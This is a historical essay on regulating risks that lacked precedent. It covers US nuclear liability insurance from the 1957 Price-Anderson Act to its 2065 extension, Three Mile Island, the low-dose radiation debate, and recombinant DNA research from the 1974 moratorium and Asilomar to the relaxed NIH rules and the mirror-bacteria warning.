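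Butler's *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* (1959), an insurer's account, called the potential catastrophe "without parallel in past experience", yet opened by calling most nuclear insurance an extension of coverage that companies had sold for years, such as product liability and transport. Even the long delay between a dose of radiation and a cancer had a partial precedent, because insurers had already dealt with dust diseases and hearing loss, which also appear slowly.

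None of this produced a price. Butler admitted that setting one was largely "flying by the seat of your pants". The insurers' committees looked for other property of very high value with little chance of loss. They considered the suspension bridges around New York City and the big ocean liners, but could draw nothing conclusive from either. They then compared the cover with a stand-by loan, in which a bank promises to lend money if the customer needs it. Banks charged between a quarter and a half of one percent a year for the promise alone, which on $60 million came to between $150,000 and $300,000. The insurers' quotes for that amount of cover ran from $30,500 to $364,000, depending on a reactor's type, use, power, location and containment (the outer shell meant to hold in any release).

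The bank loan was a useful comparison because it had nothing to do with reactors. It showed what investors charge to risk a large sum they hardly expect to lose, and that charge changes little when the possible cause of loss is new. The comparison still holds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover. That is 0.22%, slightly below the best bank rate of the 1950s. The insurers also protected their customers in case premiums proved too high. They agreed with the tax authorities to hold unspent loss money for ten years and then begin returning it.

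The amount of cover was a harder problem than the price. Butler recalled that in 1954 a $5 million policy was "a big deal" and that the world market probably could not have covered more than $20 million for any one risk. By 1959 nearly 250 companies had joined two pools, which together offered $60 million per reactor site. The pools were a large commercial innovation that needed no new law, but the reactor builders wanted protection against losses many times greater.

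### A problem left out of the 1954 debate

Everyone involved in the 1954 Atomic Energy Act foresaw the liability problem. Green, who helped draft the act as a lawyer at the Atomic Energy Commission, recalls in *Nuclear Power* (1973) an understanding, "tacit at least", that nobody would raise liability while Congress was considering the bill, in case it frightened the public into opposing it. An executive from General Electric mentioned liability once in the published hearings. Within weeks of the bill's passage, industry leaders met to discuss what they now called the insurance problem.

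Congress would protect the nuclear industry from liability only if reactors posed an extraordinary risk, but proof of such a risk might persuade Congress not to allow reactors near cities. Industry witnesses tended to compare the possible damage with their companies' assets and avoided giving a dollar figure. At a 1956 hearing, an insurance spokesman and the committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, found that each had seen a private estimate he could not reveal. Anderson said that his, a composite of "a hundred guesses", put the damage at $5 billion.

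How far the lack of insurance held companies back is uncertain. A panel that advised Congress in January 1956 thought the industry had two or three years to learn more before the problem could delay anyone, and it called a federal insurance program a threat to private enterprise. The president of Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, said in 1955 that the lack of insurance would not slow his reactor. A year later he said he would build it but would not load the fuel until somebody solved the problem. In March 1957 General Electric told Congress that without a law it would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois. Both companies stood to gain from giving these warnings. But directors could reasonably refuse to stake a whole company on one power station, and insurers had refused to take the same risk with their own money.

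Representative Chet Holifield argued that if "hardheaded insurance companies" would not fully cover a reactor, the government should build reactors itself at isolated sites until it had more experience. The industry agreed with him that the risk had no adequate precedent, but it wanted a limit on reactor owners' liability instead.

### The accident study of 1957

Anderson had asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a proper estimate of the damage, and Brookhaven National Laboratory led the work. The Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* appeared in March 1957 and became known by its document number, WASH-740. The researchers imagined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, enough for 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, near a large body of water and about 30 miles from a major city. They assumed it had run for 180 days,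 long enough to build up nearly a full load of fission products, the intensely radioactive remains of split atoms. They then analyzed three accidents under different weather conditions.

In the mildest case, the fission products would escape from the core but stay inside the containment. Injuries to the public would be unlikely, and losses would come from evacuation and temporary loss of land use. The middle case would release the gases, the iodine and a little strontium, and kill between 2 and 900 people. In the worst case, half the fission products would reach the open air. Depending on the weather and the size of the particles, this would kill between zero and 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000, and cause between $500,000 and about $7 billion in property damage.

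The researchers had much more trouble estimating probability. Too few reactors had run for too short a time to give an accident rate, and nobody could reliably estimate how likely each part was to fail. Some of the experts they consulted refused to guess. Others put the chance of a major release outside the containment at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, but the report warned that such numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

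The report used the estimates anyway for one comparison. Under the most pessimistic estimate, 100 reactors would have a major release about once in a thousand years. If each release killed 3,000 people, the average would be three deaths a year in a country of some 170 million, or roughly one chance in 50 million for each person. The report compared this with a one in 5,000 chance of dying in a car accident. But Congress needed to know who could pay for 3,000 deaths at once, which can't be worked out from the average risk to one person.

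### Who pays after a $2 billion accident

The Atomic Energy Commission wanted the government to cover all damage above what private insurance would pay, because nobody could estimate the maximum. Anderson, who had run an insurance agency, thought Congress would never approve an unlimited commitment. Mazuzan and Walker report that his committee's staff director suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Congress kept that figure even though WASH-740 estimated worst-case damage about fourteen times higher. Uncertainty about the risk was at least as good a reason for unlimited coverage as for a cap, so the particular limit in the law had more to do with the federal budget than with the novelty of the technology.

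President Dwight Eisenhower signed the act on September 2, 1957. The owner of a large reactor had to carry all the private insurance available, then $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The protection covered anyone who might be liable, including the company that designed the reactor and an airline whose plane crashed into it. The act capped total liability for one accident at $560 million, including legal costs. Victims still had to win their cases under state law, which in many states meant proving negligence.

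Under the 1957 rules, if an accident did $2 billion of damage to the public and the courts accepted every claim, the insurers would pay $60 million and the government $500 million. The reactor's owner and builder would owe nothing more. Victims would receive 28 cents for each dollar lost, less legal costs, and would have to ask Congress for the remaining $1.44 billion.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the present rules. If an accident caused $2 billion in damage, the site's own insurance would pay the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 participating reactors would split the remaining $1.5 billion equally, at about $15.8 million per reactor. The law caps each reactor's contribution at $24.7 million a year and about $158 million in total, so the owners could pay their full share within a year. Victims would receive full compensation, and the government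 would pay nothing.

The newest designs are an exception because reactors that produce less than 100 megawatts of electricity do not take part in the shared system and still come under the $560 million limit. The third column assumes that such a plant carries the most insurance the rules can require.

| Who bears the $2 billion | 1957 rules | Today, large reactor | Today, reactor under 100 megawatts |
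|---|---|---|---|
| The site's insurers | $60 million | $500 million | $74 million |
| Owners of all large reactors | nothing | $1,500 million | nothing |
| Federal government | $500 million | nothing | $486 million |
| Victims, unless Congress votes more | $1,440 million | nothing | $1,440 million |

A small reactor holds less radioactive material and is less likely to do so much damage, but its liability limit has not risen in nearly seventy years, while consumer prices have risen about elevenfold. Inflation also makes the improvement for large reactors look bigger than it is. Damage of $2 billion in 1957 would be about $22 billion in today's money, while the present limit for one large reactor is about $16.3 billion. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion. Liability for a similar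 accident in the United States would be limited to $47.8 billion.

### A temporary law that lasted

In 1957 the congressional committee explained that the government's authority to cover new reactors would end in August 1967, because by then "the problems of reactor safety will be solved" and insurers would have enough experience to cover reactors without government help. That forecast was wrong. By 1965 no reactor accident had injured the public, but a few years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about the risk of an event that experts expect once in many thousands of years. Insurers had raised their cover only to $74 million. Every industry witness asked for an extension, and Congress granted ten more years.

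Brookhaven had meanwhile begun to update WASH-740 for the larger reactors companies were ordering. The Atomic Energy Commission did not publish the results. Its chairman told Congress only that the damage could be "substantially more" than in the earlier study, and that a catastrophe was even less likely than people had thought. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the update's figures as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage.

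Congress renewed the law again in 1975 and began to replace the government's promise with the shared payments by reactor owners. By then the industry had enough reactors to insure itself, perhaps the best reason to have waited. The next renewal, in 1988, raised the limit from about $700 million to about $7 billion. *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry*, a law journal note from 1990, argues that a "temporary, catalytic measure" had by then become permanent and had kept the industry from treating safety as an ordinary business cost. The note also explains that companies stopped building reactors because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and the average cost of construction rose from $161 per kilowatt around 1970 to $2,416 in the mid-1980s. Cost overruns caused financial losses on reactors more often than the catastrophes that the 1957 debate had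 concentrated on.

Congress let the authority lapse more than once. Brown (2021), in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*, records that the government could not extend the system to new power plants for about six months from August 2002, and again from the end of 2003 until August 2005. These gaps do not show whether companies would build plants without the law, because existing reactors kept their protection for as long as they held a license, and the industry had ordered no new reactors in the United States for decades.

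The 2005 renewal ran to the end of 2025. In March 2024 Congress included another renewal in a large spending law and, according to Beyond Nuclear's *Biden approves extension of Price-Anderson Act*, held no hearings on it. The new date in the U.S. Code is December 31, 2065. The industry still regards the limit as a condition for building any new reactor, so the special rule has created a constituency for keeping it.

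### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started correctly, but an instrument misled the operators into thinking there was too much water in the system. They cut the flow, and about half of the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, and people living nearby received very small doses.

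For years safety analysts had concentrated on a different accident, the sudden break of the largest pipe in the cooling system. Regulators required companies to show that their reactors could survive it, and many people assumed that a design that could cope with the largest leak could cope with smaller ones. This is roughly true of the pumps but not of the operators, because a large break does its damage in minutes, while a small leak can go on for hours, giving operators more time to misunderstand what is happening.

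In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, published the Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. His team traced thousands of sequences of failures and estimated the chance of each step, using methods from the military and space programs. They found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk of a core meltdown than large pipe breaks did.

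The study became better known for its comparisons with other hazards. One was that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. The nuclear figure counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out later cancers. In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, which outside reviewers had criticized as misleading. By then, the finding about small leaks had changed little in the control rooms.

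A still clearer warning had come on September 24, 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A misleading water level led the operators there, too, to cut the emergency flow. The core survived because they found the open valve after about twenty minutes and the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. In February 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned his managers that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core and asked them to send operators new instructions. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that his request had stalled inside the company and that the plant had received no such instructions.

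The failure to foresee the accident at Three Mile Island therefore came from poor communication rather than a lack of precedents. The best precedent had occurred eighteen months earlier at a nearly identical reactor. Engineers recognized it, but the industry had no reliable way to pass the lesson between control rooms. Within a year of the accident, the industry set up an institute to share operating experience.

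The forecasts of 1957 matched the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island fairly well. The damage to the public resembled the mildest case in WASH-740, with losses from evacuation and hardly any from radiation. Insurers paid families' living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in total, including the cost of lawsuits that lasted until 2003. The experts of 1957 had guessed that fission products would escape from a reactor vessel but stay inside the containment between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 reactor-years. American power reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by 1979, so one accident fits the pessimistic end of that range, although a single event cannot test it properly. The Reactor Safety Study described how a core might melt better than it estimated how often that would happen. Its estimate of one melted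 core in 20,000 reactor-years would have made an accident by 1979 a one-in-fifty event.

The plant's owner faced the largest expense. Cleaning up the reactor took more than a decade and cost about a billion dollars, and Price–Anderson did not cover it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance for such cleanups.

### Whether radiation needs its own rules

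Butler complained in 1959 that the public worried about a tiny increase in background radiation while cars killed 40,000 people a year. His complaint is part of a long argument over what Hecht calls nuclear exceptionalism. The scientific side of that argument concerns very small doses. Regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, so that no dose is safe. An average American receives a dose of about three millisieverts a year from natural sources. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, which recommends standards, puts the risk of fatal cancer at roughly 5% for 1,000 millisieverts. On the linear model, if a million people each received one millisievert, about 50 would die of cancer as a result.

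Nobody could check that prediction by counting deaths, because around 200,000 of those million people will die of cancer anyway, and chance alone could easily move the total by several hundred. Scientists therefore have to extrapolate from the effects of higher doses, such as those received by the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they argue about how risk varies with dose.

Supporters of the linear model point out that a single track of radiation can damage DNA in a way that a cell may repair wrongly. A committee of the US National Academies endorsed the model in 2006. In 2023 David Richardson and colleagues reported on nearly 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. They found that the rate of death from solid cancers rose with dose, even among workers who had received only low doses. Critics answer that cells repair damage better when it arrives slowly.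 The French academies of science and medicine argued in 2005 that the model probably exaggerates the risk of small doses. Critics also say that fear of such doses does harm of its own, and the evacuation at Fukushima killed many elderly and sick people. The worker study is strong evidence against the claim that low doses are harmless, but it cannot settle the effect of a dose of one or two millisieverts.

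Three petitioners asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2015 to abandon the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk, and it refused in 2021. On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the commission to reconsider. He said in the executive order that the model lacked a sound scientific basis and led to absurd results, such as protecting people from less radiation than they receive from nature. He also criticized the related rule that companies must keep doses as low as they reasonably can, even below the legal limit, and told the commission to consider fixed limits instead. The order allowed nine months for proposed rules and eighteen, until November 2026, for final ones. Courts expect an agency that reverses itself to give reasons, so the commission has to explain in any new rule what has changed since 2021.

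The linear model is less specific to nuclear power than either side tends to suggest. The Environmental Protection Agency makes the same assumption about many chemicals that cause cancer, unless it has good evidence of a threshold. Changing the model for radiation alone could therefore create an exception that favors the nuclear industry. It could also affect compensation, because people who develop cancer years after a reactor accident must prove that the radiation caused it. That is already very difficult, and a federal rule that treated small doses as harmless would probably make it harder.

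## Recombinant DNA from the 1974 moratorium to relaxed rules

In July 1974, eleven American molecular biologists asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with DNA, including work that many of the eleven were eager to do. Like the reactor owners of 1957, they had no record of accidents from which to estimate the danger, but the reactor owners had asked for a limit on liability rather than a pause in their work. The US government issued detailed safety rules in 1976 and began to relax them at the end of 1978.

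### Cutting and joining DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA assembled from pieces of different origin, often from different species. Talbot (1983) explains the usual procedure in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, alongside their main chromosome. A scientist extracts the loops and cuts them open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at a particular sequence. She cuts the DNA of another organism, say a frog, in the same way and mixes the two. Some loops close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. She then returns the loops to bacteria, which copy the frog DNA every time they divide. The new piece usually makes up less than a thousandth of a bacterium's DNA, so the bacterium gains at most about one gene.

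The work became much easier in 1972, when researchers in California found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any DNA cut by the same enzyme. In June 1973 one of them, Herbert Boyer, told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford University had used EcoRI to join two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. Somebody exclaimed, "Now we can combine any DNA." *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes these events. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, through most of the controversy.

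Most of these experiments used *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium whose wild strains live in the human gut. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about the plan and phoned Berg to object. Pollack later described such research as a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Time's *Doomsday* describes the fear of a "slow-ticking cancer time bomb" in the gut. Berg consulted other colleagues, found that some shared Pollack's doubts, and dropped the experiment.

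Millions of people had already received SV40 through polio vaccine. Manufacturers had grown poliovirus in monkey kidney cells, and around 1960 researchers discovered that SV40 had contaminated some of the vaccine. In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to the Asilomar conference center in California to review what they knew about cancer viruses. They found no sign that cancer had become more common among the people vaccinated, though they wanted a larger study to be sure. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who worked on hybrids of SV40, recalled that the meeting left the participants less worried about laboratory viruses. But Pollack feared what SV40 genes would do inside a gut bacterium, and the vaccinations provided no evidence about that.

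### Three billion years of evolution

After Boyer's talk, the conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In the committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) warned that the new experiments would create "novel types of infectious DNA elements" whose properties nobody could fully predict. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

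Other scientists made much bolder claims. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff called genetic engineering "an irreversible attack on the biosphere" (quoted in Khan, 2008, *then your eyes shall be opened, and ye shall be as gods*). Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired biology at the California Institute of Technology, told Time that biologists had become "custodians of great and terrible power". The biochemist Liebe Cavalieri compared the danger with the atomic bomb, nerve gas and damage to the ozone layer (article reproduced in *Dr. Liebe Frank Cavalieri (born 1919)*). He thought people could control all of those, at least in theory, but could not call back a new form of life.

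George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate, said in *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?* (1976) that a change to a single amino acid, one link in a protein chain, takes six million years on average to become the norm in a species. Biologists could now make far larger changes at once. Wald's figure describes how slowly a mutation spreads by inheritance, so it applies poorly to bacteria, which also pass genes directly to one another. Antibiotic resistance had spread among them this way within a few decades.

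Berg and colleagues feared that *E. coli* might pass its new genes to disease-causing bacteria in the gut. But the more easily bacteria exchange genes, the less likely it is that genes first crossed between distant species in a laboratory. Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard, argued that gut bacteria live among the remains of dead human cells and must have picked up human DNA many times. Nobody had observed this, and a rare natural event would not prove that it was safe to grow billions of identical hybrids on purpose. Still, Davis had found a reason to doubt that the mechanism was new, and Wald's argument about six million years did not address it.

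### The letter of 1974

Berg and colleagues asked scientists to voluntarily halt two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. They also asked scientists to think carefully before putting any animal DNA into bacteria, because much of it contains sequences also found in tumor viruses.

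Even this letter relied on a comparison with nature. It let scientists go on combining resistances to medically useful antibiotics if plasmids with the same combination already existed there. The signers assumed that some of the new combinations had already arisen in nature with tolerable results, which was close to what Davis would argue.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first in the history of science and says that everyone observed it. The closest precedent was Leo Szilard's attempt in 1939 to stop fellow physicists from publishing results on nuclear fission. Aidinoff and Kaiser point out in *We've Been Here Before* that Szilard wanted to restrict information, not the research itself. Some physicists refused, and when Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, they concluded that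 a bomb must be possible. The biologists asked for more than Szilard had, but they published everything, and hardly anyone expected a war to depend on whether their colleagues agreed.

### Asilomar, February 1975

The signers had also called for an international meeting. About 150 scientists from 13 countries, nearly all molecular biologists, came to Asilomar on February 24, 1975, to decide how the work should resume. Sixteen journalists agreed not to file stories until the meeting ended.

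Laboratories had handled dangerous microbes for nearly a century, and some microbiologists had died of the infections they studied. Yet many of the scientists at Asilomar had come from chemistry or physics and had little training in handling such microbes. Researchers in their field worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass pipettes by mouth, protected only by a cotton plug. When a panel of plasmid specialists presented long and strict recommendations, Ephraim Anderson, a British doctor experienced with epidemics of intestinal disease, asked its members to raise their hands if they had worked with organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted sheepishly that they probably had too little experience.

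Anderson and another British scientist, William Smith, had brought experimental evidence suggesting that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that laboratories mostly used, rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. A Stanford hospital had isolated K-12 from a patient in the 1920s, and biologists had grown it ever since. The plasmid panel had also considered how unlikely K-12 was to become a dangerous germ, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb the calculations.

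The panel on animal viruses reached a more relaxed conclusion in two pages. The National Cancer Institute already had rules for laboratories that worked with tumor viruses, and the panel thought its rules for moderate-risk viruses would suit most of the new experiments. The specialists in the agents that others feared most were therefore the most willing to rely on an existing precedent. They knew these viruses well, though strict rules would also have slowed their own work. Lewis, who knew the SV40 hybrids as well as anyone, dissented and wanted scientists to wait for weaker bacteria or viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory.

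That idea, known as biological containment, gave the meeting a way to proceed. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on it, and one group of scientists stayed up that night designing a safer virus. On the third evening, a lawyer described how a court might treat an injured laboratory worker and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson reports that this made the scientists more determined to agree before somebody else decided for them.

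On the last morning, Berg called for a show of hands on a statement that allowed most experiments to go ahead under precautions matched to their risk. Only four or five people voted against it. Two of them, Cohen and James Watson, had signed the 1974 letter. Watson had already called for an end to the moratorium, and Maxine Singer, one of the organizers, had asked him what had changed in six months. No new experiment had shown that the work was either safe or dangerous. An NIH advisory committee met for the first time the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

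### The rules of 1976

The NIH guidelines, issued in the summer of 1976, banned some experiments and assigned each of the others a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. Talbot describes the physical levels:

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Those of a hospital laboratory that grows microbes from patients |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain steps |
| P3 | Air flows inward throughout the laboratory |
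| P4 | Airtight cabinets, which scientists reach into through gloves |

Ordinary K-12 bacteria with approved plasmids or viruses met the EK1 level of biological containment. To reach EK2 or EK3, scientists had to weaken the bacteria further and prove to the NIH committee that they had done so. They made strains that needed nutrients scarce outside the laboratory and that died in sunlight or in the bile acids of the gut.

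Hospitals used P1 precautions to grow germs that had already made somebody ill. Many scientists who wanted to put a harmless animal gene into a laboratory strain therefore needed stronger protection than a technician growing a patient's infection. At Asilomar, a panel had put "shotgun" experiments, in which a scientist cuts up all of an animal's DNA and inserts the unknown pieces into bacteria one by one, in its highest class of risk. Time reported that David Hogness of Stanford had isolated 36 fruit fly genes this way, and that critics feared an unknown gene could make its host dangerous. The panel had worried most about mammals because it thought their DNA was more likely to contain something that infects humans.

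The guidelines bound only institutions with federal funding. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, and committees heard more than 100 witnesses, but no bill reached the floor of either house. Companies could still ignore the guidelines, though many later voluntarily submitted their plans for approval.

### Cambridge decides for itself

On the evening in June 1976 when officials announced the guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said. The city council asked for a halt to all P3 and P4 work while a review board studied the question. The board's members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none of them had any prior knowledge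 of recombinant DNA.

The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony, much of it in public sessions twice a week. In January 1977 it recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules, with additions including a city biohazards committee and laboratory inspections. The council adopted an ordinance the next month. Several other towns, such as Princeton and Berkeley, also made the federal rules binding.

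Aidinoff and Kaiser credit the ordinance with building the trust that helped Cambridge become a center of the biotechnology industry, nicknamed "Genetown". The ordinance did not drive the industry away, but it is harder to show that it attracted companies, which had an obvious reason to settle next to Harvard and MIT. The board reached much the same scientific conclusions as the NIH, but its members, unlike molecular biologists, had nothing to gain from the research, and they reached those conclusions independently after hearing both sides.

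### Testing the bacteria

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that a foreign gene could not make K-12 dangerous. To cause an epidemic, a germ needs a combination of traits that let it reach the gut, hold on there, outgrow the resident bacteria, do damage and spread to other people. K-12 had lost some of these abilities during fifty years in the laboratory, and one added gene would not restore them all. The specialists reasoned from known gut diseases, as Anderson had wanted the Asilomar panel to do more than two years earlier.

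Tests of the weakened strains gave more mixed results. *D-Alanine-Controlled Transient Intestinal Mono-Colonization with Non-Laboratory-Adapted Commensal E. coli Strain HS*, a paper on later strains of this type, reviews two of these strains. Chi1776 did not survive passage through rats that had no gut bacteria of their own, even though it had no competitors there. DP50 settled permanently in such animals when they received more than ten million cells, because a few mutants had recovered the ability to make a missing nutrient. When researchers gave weakened strains to human volunteers, some survived in greater numbers than the designers had predicted.

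The best-known experiment addressed the original fear about tumor viruses. A team under Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and causes tumors in newborn hamsters. They inserted its DNA into plasmids, put the plasmids into weakened K-12, and fed the live bacteria to mice or injected them. If the virus escaped from the bacteria, the mice would produce antibodies to it. The guidelines required P4 containment, and no suitable laboratory was ready. According to Time, the NIH fitted out a white trailer behind barbed wire for such "worst case" tests and converted abandoned germ-warfare laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Fredrickson concedes in the preface to his memoir that the rules had "paradoxically hobbled" the effort to measure the risks.

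Rowe and Martin's team published the results in *Science* in 1979. Mice that received live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. The team did produce infections by injecting mice with material carrying two copies joined end to end, though far less readily than with the virus itself. They concluded that putting a virus into K-12 made the virus much less dangerous.

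Critics drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They compared the altered bacteria with ordinary K-12, which cannot transmit a tumor virus, and saw a new route of infection. Both comparisons are legitimate. Comparing the altered bacteria with the virus is more useful for deciding how a laboratory that already handles polyoma should work with it, while comparing them with ordinary K-12 matters more if the altered strain might escape and multiply.

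The historian Susan Wright makes the more serious accusation that scientists designed the tests to reassure the public. Grist quotes a transcript she found of a planning meeting, where one participant called the matter "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Others preferred to avoid known pathogens, although one conceded that using them would make more scientific sense. This is good evidence that politics influenced the choice of experiment. Grist also alleges that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal, but that is wrong at least about polyoma, since one of the team's papers in *Science* was about tumors in hamsters.

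### Loosening the rules

The NIH issued its revised guidelines on December 22, 1978, before the polyoma team had published anything, so the decision was based mostly on the judgment reached at Falmouth and on several years of work without an accident. The revision lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted some. It also enlarged the advisory committee, which had been almost entirely scientists, to 25 members, at least six of whom had to know about law, public attitudes, the environment or similar subjects.

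The revision was slow because the 1976 rules included no procedure for changing them. The NIH published drafts, held hearings and mailed a 136-page proposal to more than 2,500 people. The new version let anyone propose an amendment, and from then on the NIH changed the rules about every three months.

By then, signers of the 1974 letter were among those pushing to relax the rules. In 1977 some of them drafted a statement that called their earlier fears exaggerated and opposed any legislation. They cited more than 250 studies that had caused no harm, and growing signs that similar combinations of genes arise in nature. When the advisory committee voted in September 1979 to exempt most work with K-12, one member protested that nobody had tested whether weakened strains could pass genes to the bacteria that make up most of the gut's population. The exemption went ahead, and by about 1982 local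 committees handled most of the work that was still regulated.

### Harms that never came, and questions nobody asked

By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of altered strains without any demonstrated hazard. Strict containment might have prevented some accidents in the first years, but it cannot explain the safety record of the decades since, when most of this work has been done under ordinary precautions. A paper in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) had warned of *E. coli* "churning out insulin in our guts" and proposed getting insulin by collecting more pig pancreases. Bacteria in steel tanks now make much of the world's insulin, and no one has been infected with insulin-producing bacteria.

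People who reasoned from known germs therefore made better predictions than those who stressed novelty. Their comparisons were already available in 1975, so this judgment doesn't depend only on hindsight, but they were not yet strong enough to settle the matter. Scientists knew a lot about K-12 but very little about what animal genes would do inside it. Some suspected, correctly, that bacteria would usually be unable to express animal genes without help, but they could not prove it without doing the experiments.

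The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, defends the caution in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He argues that scientists already knew that microbes and tumor viruses could harm laboratory workers, and had no firm basis for estimating the new risk. He estimates that the caution delayed research by two or three years at most. A commentary preserved by the National Library of Medicine argues that everyone would have been "much better off" if nuclear engineers and pesticide chemists had been as careful.

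The restrictions hurt industry more. *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (Fornell, 1977) shows that companies could not use the technique on *Streptomyces*, the bacteria that make most antibiotics, because the rules demanded P4 laboratories that did not exist and safety certificates that would take years of work. Even so, the mistake did less harm than those in the other cases, because the NIH enforced its guidelines through research grants and could amend them without Congress. Had one of the 16 bills passed, scientists would have had to persuade legislators to repeal a law, as the nuclear industry did for years after 1946. The NIH did not change its definition of recombinant DNA, which determines what the rules cover, between 1976 and 1990, so the rules for an organism still depended partly on how it had been made. Governments later had to decide whether to regulate crops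 on the same basis.

The organizers of Asilomar limited the agenda to laboratory safety. One critic joked in Time that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade." A group called Science for the People sent the meeting an open letter asking for public participation before the work resumed, but the participants never formally discussed it. They also did not discuss who would own the results, although Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method three months earlier. Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric, who was in the audience, won the 1980 Supreme Court case that allowed patents on living organisms. That ruling and a law on university patents from the same year changed biology more than any accident did.

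Weapons were the most dangerous omission. A treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the meeting. The Soviet Union, which had sent delegates to Asilomar, was a party to the treaty but was secretly building an enormous weapons program. Its scientists went on to develop dangerous bacteria that resisted several antibiotics, work that Berg and his colleagues had asked scientists worldwide not to do. Biologists in 1975 had a good precedent for this as well, in the germ-warfare programs that governments had run since the Second World War. They could have learned a great deal from those programs about what a state might do with the method, though little about accidents with K-12.

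Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes the scientists' self-policing as a small part of a larger process in which towns, officials and residents played a large role. This fairly corrects the legend of Asilomar, which people have since invoked as a model for other technologies, including AI. It doesn't mean the scientists were wrong to speak up first, since Vellucci was unlikely to hold a hearing about a danger that no biologist had mentioned. In February 2025, fifty years after the original conference, some 300 people met at Asilomar. The organizers invited lawyers, ethicists and security specialists as well as biologists, and the program included biological weapons and a new warning about an organism that nobody had yet built.

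### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of small proteins, and some are promising drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a whole living cell made of these mirror-image molecules.

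In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought that building one would take at least a decade. Some of them, including Adamala, had been working toward that goal but had stopped. They asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They wanted research on mirror molecules for medicine to continue.

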